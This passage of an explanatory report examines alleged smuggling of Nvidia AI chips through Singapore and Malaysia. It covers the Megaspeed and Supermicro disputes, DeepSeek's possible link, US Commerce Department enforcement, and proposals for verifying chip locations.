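The police statements of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 do not mention DeepSeek or Nvidia, and they do not name China as a destination. The official basis for calling this "the Nvidia chips case" is therefore Shanmugam's assessment that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

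The dates allow for a connection to DeepSeek, since the alleged deception covers the months in which it built V3 and R1. But the alleged deception began after the United States had banned H800 exports to China, so these servers cannot be the source of any H800s that DeepSeek bought lawfully before the ban. They would be relevant to V3 only if DeepSeek acquired chips after the ban or used some that it has not disclosed.

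There were probably enough chips too. Servers for training AI models commonly hold eight chips. At that rate, the 917 servers in Shi's case would contain 7,336, more than three times the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using for V3. Boult puts the purchases at more than US$100 million, an average of at least about US$109,000 per server. Eight chips at US$30,000 each would cost US$240,000, not counting the rest of the server. The average price could have been that high, since Boult gives only a minimum, but some servers may have held fewer or cheaper chips. Other large AI developers could also have used such servers.

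Shanmugam asked the Malaysian government where the servers had gone, and Malaysian authorities began investigating whether anyone had broken the country's laws, according to VOI's *Three Men Accused Of Dell And Super Micro In Server Fraud Cases*. Singapore has not published an answer from Malaysia, so its public record does not show where the servers went after Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that police had sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", but it did not disclose what, if anything, Malaysia had told them.

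### Megaspeed

The ministry issued that statement to explain a separate part of the investigation, which concerns Megaspeed International. The Singapore company provides computing for AI and has reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Police and customs have been investigating it since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. US authorities are also examining the company, but Singapore has not charged it.

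Much of the attention has focused on Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident who was Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its controllers. In November 2026, news organisations reported that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, and that some officials suspected her of spying for China. Jensen Huang resigned that month but was back in the post by early December. Singapore's ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage.

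According to the ministry, Singapore learned of US interest in Huang on 24 June 2025. That day, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, a check on whether exported goods are where they are supposed to be, at Megaspeed. The company had agreed to the check, and Huang was present. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport to stop her leaving the country during the investigation.

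Police investigated whether servers that companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded there was insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence relating to those declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. For this she received a stern warning and a ban on re-entering Singapore. She left on 26 February, the day police returned her passport.

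The finding of insufficient evidence applies only to Huang, and it is weaker than a finding that nothing happened, especially since police say they could not get all the evidence they wanted. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A thorough count could show whether the chips are still in its data centres, but it would be more convincing if investigators could check the results.

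### The dispute over Supermicro

The ministry blamed part of the difficulty on Supermicro and the US government. It said that declarations by companies in Singapore were not enough to establish what had happened, so police needed records from the countries where the servers' journeys began and ended. Police asked for information about Supermicro, but the company "provided limited cooperation". Singapore officials raised the matter with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and, from September, repeatedly asked the Department of Justice and the FBI for help. By November 2026 they had received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

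Supermicro rejected the criticism the next day. A spokesperson told Fortune that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer" and that Supermicro had voluntarily provided information and engaged with all of Singapore's requests (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The ministry did not claim that Megaspeed bought servers directly from Supermicro, and Megaspeed could have acquired Supermicro servers through an intermediary without being its customer. Supermicro said that it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials, but only that it was "engaging with" requests from Singapore, which does not necessarily mean handing over everything that police want. Without the correspondence, outsiders cannot tell whether Supermicro withheld anything important.

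The disagreement could also affect the cases already in court. Police treat Supermicro as a victim of both the Aperia officers and Li, so prosecutors may need its records and its employees' testimony to prove what the defendants told the company and whether it relied on their answers. US prosecutors have charged one of Supermicro's co-founders in a separate smuggling case, and he denies the charges. They have not charged the company.

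US officials have not publicly answered Singapore's complaint. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that the FBI did not respond to questions from The Straits Times, the Justice Department pointed to an earlier press release about the co-founder's arrest, and the State Department had nothing to add. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, discussed the facts of the Megaspeed case with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. The two governments agreed to keep talking, but did not say whether Singapore would get the information it had been requesting for more than a year.

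## How did the affair change US enforcement against chip diversion?

As of 5 December 2026, no US agency had announced a charge or penalty against DeepSeek over chips, or a finding that it had obtained restricted ones. No agency had said whether the inquiry was still open.

The US government came close to blacklisting DeepSeek. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding the company to the Entity List, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026. American firms need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on this list, and the government is likely to refuse one. But a listing takes effect only after the Commerce Department publishes it, and two people told Reuters that the department had held back the listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. The department's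 Bureau of Industry and Security did not comment on DeepSeek.

Even a published listing would not have settled whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips. The government can list a foreign company for acting against US security or foreign policy interests without finding that it broke the export rules, according to BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Reuters did not report the committee's reasons. In 2025 a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. The accusation, as Reuters reported it, did not specify a country or whether any chips reached DeepSeek.

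People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The law firm Miller & Chevalier counted 143 entities that BIS added between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, which fits that account. Another source told Reuters that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to universities but had not listed them.

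Listing DeepSeek would probably have done little to stop it from getting Blackwells, since anyone sending them to China already needed a licence. It would have had more effect on weaker chips, software and other goods that DeepSeek could still buy freely.

### Did the controls leak, or did they fail?

DeepSeek's success encouraged both supporters and opponents of the chip controls. Lutnick had accused the company at his confirmation hearing, and as commerce secretary he promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement and fines, according to WilmerHale. Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had also asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment involving Nvidia chips.

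Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for tighter controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek had some chips that Washington had not banned but should have, some that arrived before a ban, and some that smugglers had very likely brought in. He reasoned that a company that did so well with a limited supply of chips would do better still with an unlimited one, so the gaps should be closed.

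Jensen Huang drew the opposite lesson, calling the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men had a commercial interest in the controls, because Nvidia loses revenue when it is barred from selling chips to China and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

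Supporters and opponents of the export controls disagree mainly about what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted, and about how fast Chinese chipmakers would have improved if Nvidia had kept its customers. Whether DeepSeek smuggled chips matters less to this argument. If it trained V3 on lawful H800s, supporters can say that the 2022 limits were too loose, and opponents can say that the limits only made DeepSeek more efficient.

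The total amount of smuggling affects how well the controls work, but nobody has a reliable count. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated from public reporting that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A cluster the size of V3's, with 2,048 chips, would be a fifth of the lowest estimate and about 1.5% of the median, so the estimate is very little help in assessing any one company.

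The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Two billion dollars would buy about 67,000 chips at $30,000 each. The cases may span several years, and some of the money may have paid for server parts other than the chips. Still, if prosecutors can prove most of what they allege, the low estimate of 10,000 chips a year looks too small.

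### Checking buyers before a sale

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, lists eleven warning signs and seven checks for companies that sell advanced chips or servers containing them. Several of the signs concern the buyer's history, such as a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or one whose orders rose sharply afterwards. Others concern the premises, including a delivery address that is a home, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the machines. Another is a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

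BIS advises sellers to check when the customer was founded and who ultimately owns it, and to obtain a certificate that names the end user. It also advises them to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there, and to confirm such statements by visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor.

These are recommendations, but they make it harder for a seller to plead ignorance. The export rules forbid a company to go ahead with a sale when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to, and BIS warned that sellers may not "self-blind". Suppose a Singapore company founded in 2023 orders 300 servers for a data centre with enough power for 50. A supplier that shipped them without asking questions would struggle to argue that it had no reason for suspicion.

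BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but a company could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in one well below that threshold. DeepSeek described a cluster of 2,048 chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so that many H100s would need 256 servers and roughly 2.6 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The guidance also left much of the rental market unrestricted. In a policy statement issued the same day, BIS said that a company may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train AI models for customers headquartered in China. But the requirement applies only if the supplier knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Supplying a data centre in Malaysia that trains an ordinary chatbot for a Chinese customer does not obviously meet that test.

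Chinese companies' own data centres abroad were another weak point. BIS had stopped enforcing the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on global access to AI chips and, by June 2026, had published no replacement. Reuters described this as a possible loophole that may have let Chinese companies obtain chips outside China. BIS clarified in May 2026 guidance that exporters must consider where the end user and its ultimate parent are headquartered, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

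All these checks depend heavily on what a seller can learn before the goods ship. They would probably miss the scheme that The Information described in December 2025, because the dealers took the servers apart only after inspection.

### Checking where the chips are

Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chips that are moved after delivery. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that restricted chips have a way to verify their location before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had been moved elsewhere or tampered with.

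The bill did not prescribe a technique. One option is to time a chip's replies. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away:

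300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 750 km

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key. The method is too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor. It also gets no reply from a chip that is offline, though an unexplained silence would give inspectors a reason to visit.

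Nvidia objected to building government controls into its products, arguing in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way in and damage trust in American technology. The worry about trust had some basis, since Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier to explain alleged security risks in the H20.

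Supporters reply that confirming a chip's location does not require the power to switch it off or read its owner's data. This is a good answer to the objection about kill switches but a weaker one to the commercial objection, because foreign customers may not want a chip that helps Washington track its location, even if it reveals little else. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that customers could use to track the location of their own chips, which suggests that verification is technically feasible. But the software is optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

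### The case against Megaspeed

The main US investigation of a Singapore company began before DeepSeek released R1, so the DeepSeek affair cannot have prompted it. The Commerce Department opened the case against Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity, according to the joint statement the Justice Department published on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS inspected Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

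Scrutiny of that handover grew in November 2026 because of the reports about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang.

Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 9 November that Commerce's investigators were months into their work when it suddenly halted. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, an unnamed Commerce official told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and said Kessler had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

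The reported details do not show that the intervention by Nvidia's lawyer caused Commerce to halt its Megaspeed probe, although the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, links the two events. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back while they build a criminal case, and Kessler's reported instruction was proper. The joint statement does not resolve the matter, because it gives no date for the handover and does not mention the emails. The general counsel's approach came after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so any benefit to Nvidia would have concerned its past sales. Commerce officials said that nobody senior had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

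The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, two weeks after the Times story, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had pushed for a listing, had said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen", according to Public Trust Tracker. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the Federal Register scheduled it for publication on 25 November.

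BIS will presume that it should refuse any licence to supply these companies. The rule cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The rule does not find that any diversion took place or identify any chips that reached an unauthorised user.

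The listing probably makes little difference to Nvidia's direct sales, which the company says it ended 17 months earlier. It constrains server makers and other suppliers more, because it applies to all goods subject to the US rules, not only chips. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Reuters reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its reputation. Megaspeed also denies breaking the law, and as of 1 December prosecutors had announced no charges against it.

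### Did Commerce hold cases back?

Former officials say the trouble at Commerce went beyond one company. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, published on 16 November 2026, reports their claims that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published on 3 December, quotes one source as saying that cases had "died inside Commerce" and reports that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI instead.

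The department had already rejected similar criticism over Megaspeed, saying that it was "aggressively enforcing its rules". In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice cited the 17 defendants and an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden administration. The penalties cover every kind of export-control case, so a few large fines unrelated to chips could account for much of the rise. The prosecutions are better evidence that enforcement continued, but they do not contradict the insiders, because prosecutors can bring six strong cases while others stall at Commerce. If investigators did take their evidence to the FBI, some of the prosecutions may have begun that way. Neither the penalties nor the prosecutions show how Commerce handled the DeepSeek inquiry.

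Congress has begun asking about both Nvidia and the department. In November the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Jensen Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December. He acknowledged the smuggling but said Nvidia had complied with export controls, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A Justice Department official said the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

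Huang could explain what Nvidia knew about its customers and why its general counsel wrote to BIS, but not what happened inside the government afterwards. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. Senators could ask him whether anyone at Commerce slowed the smuggling cases, and why the department never published the DeepSeek listing its own committee had approved.
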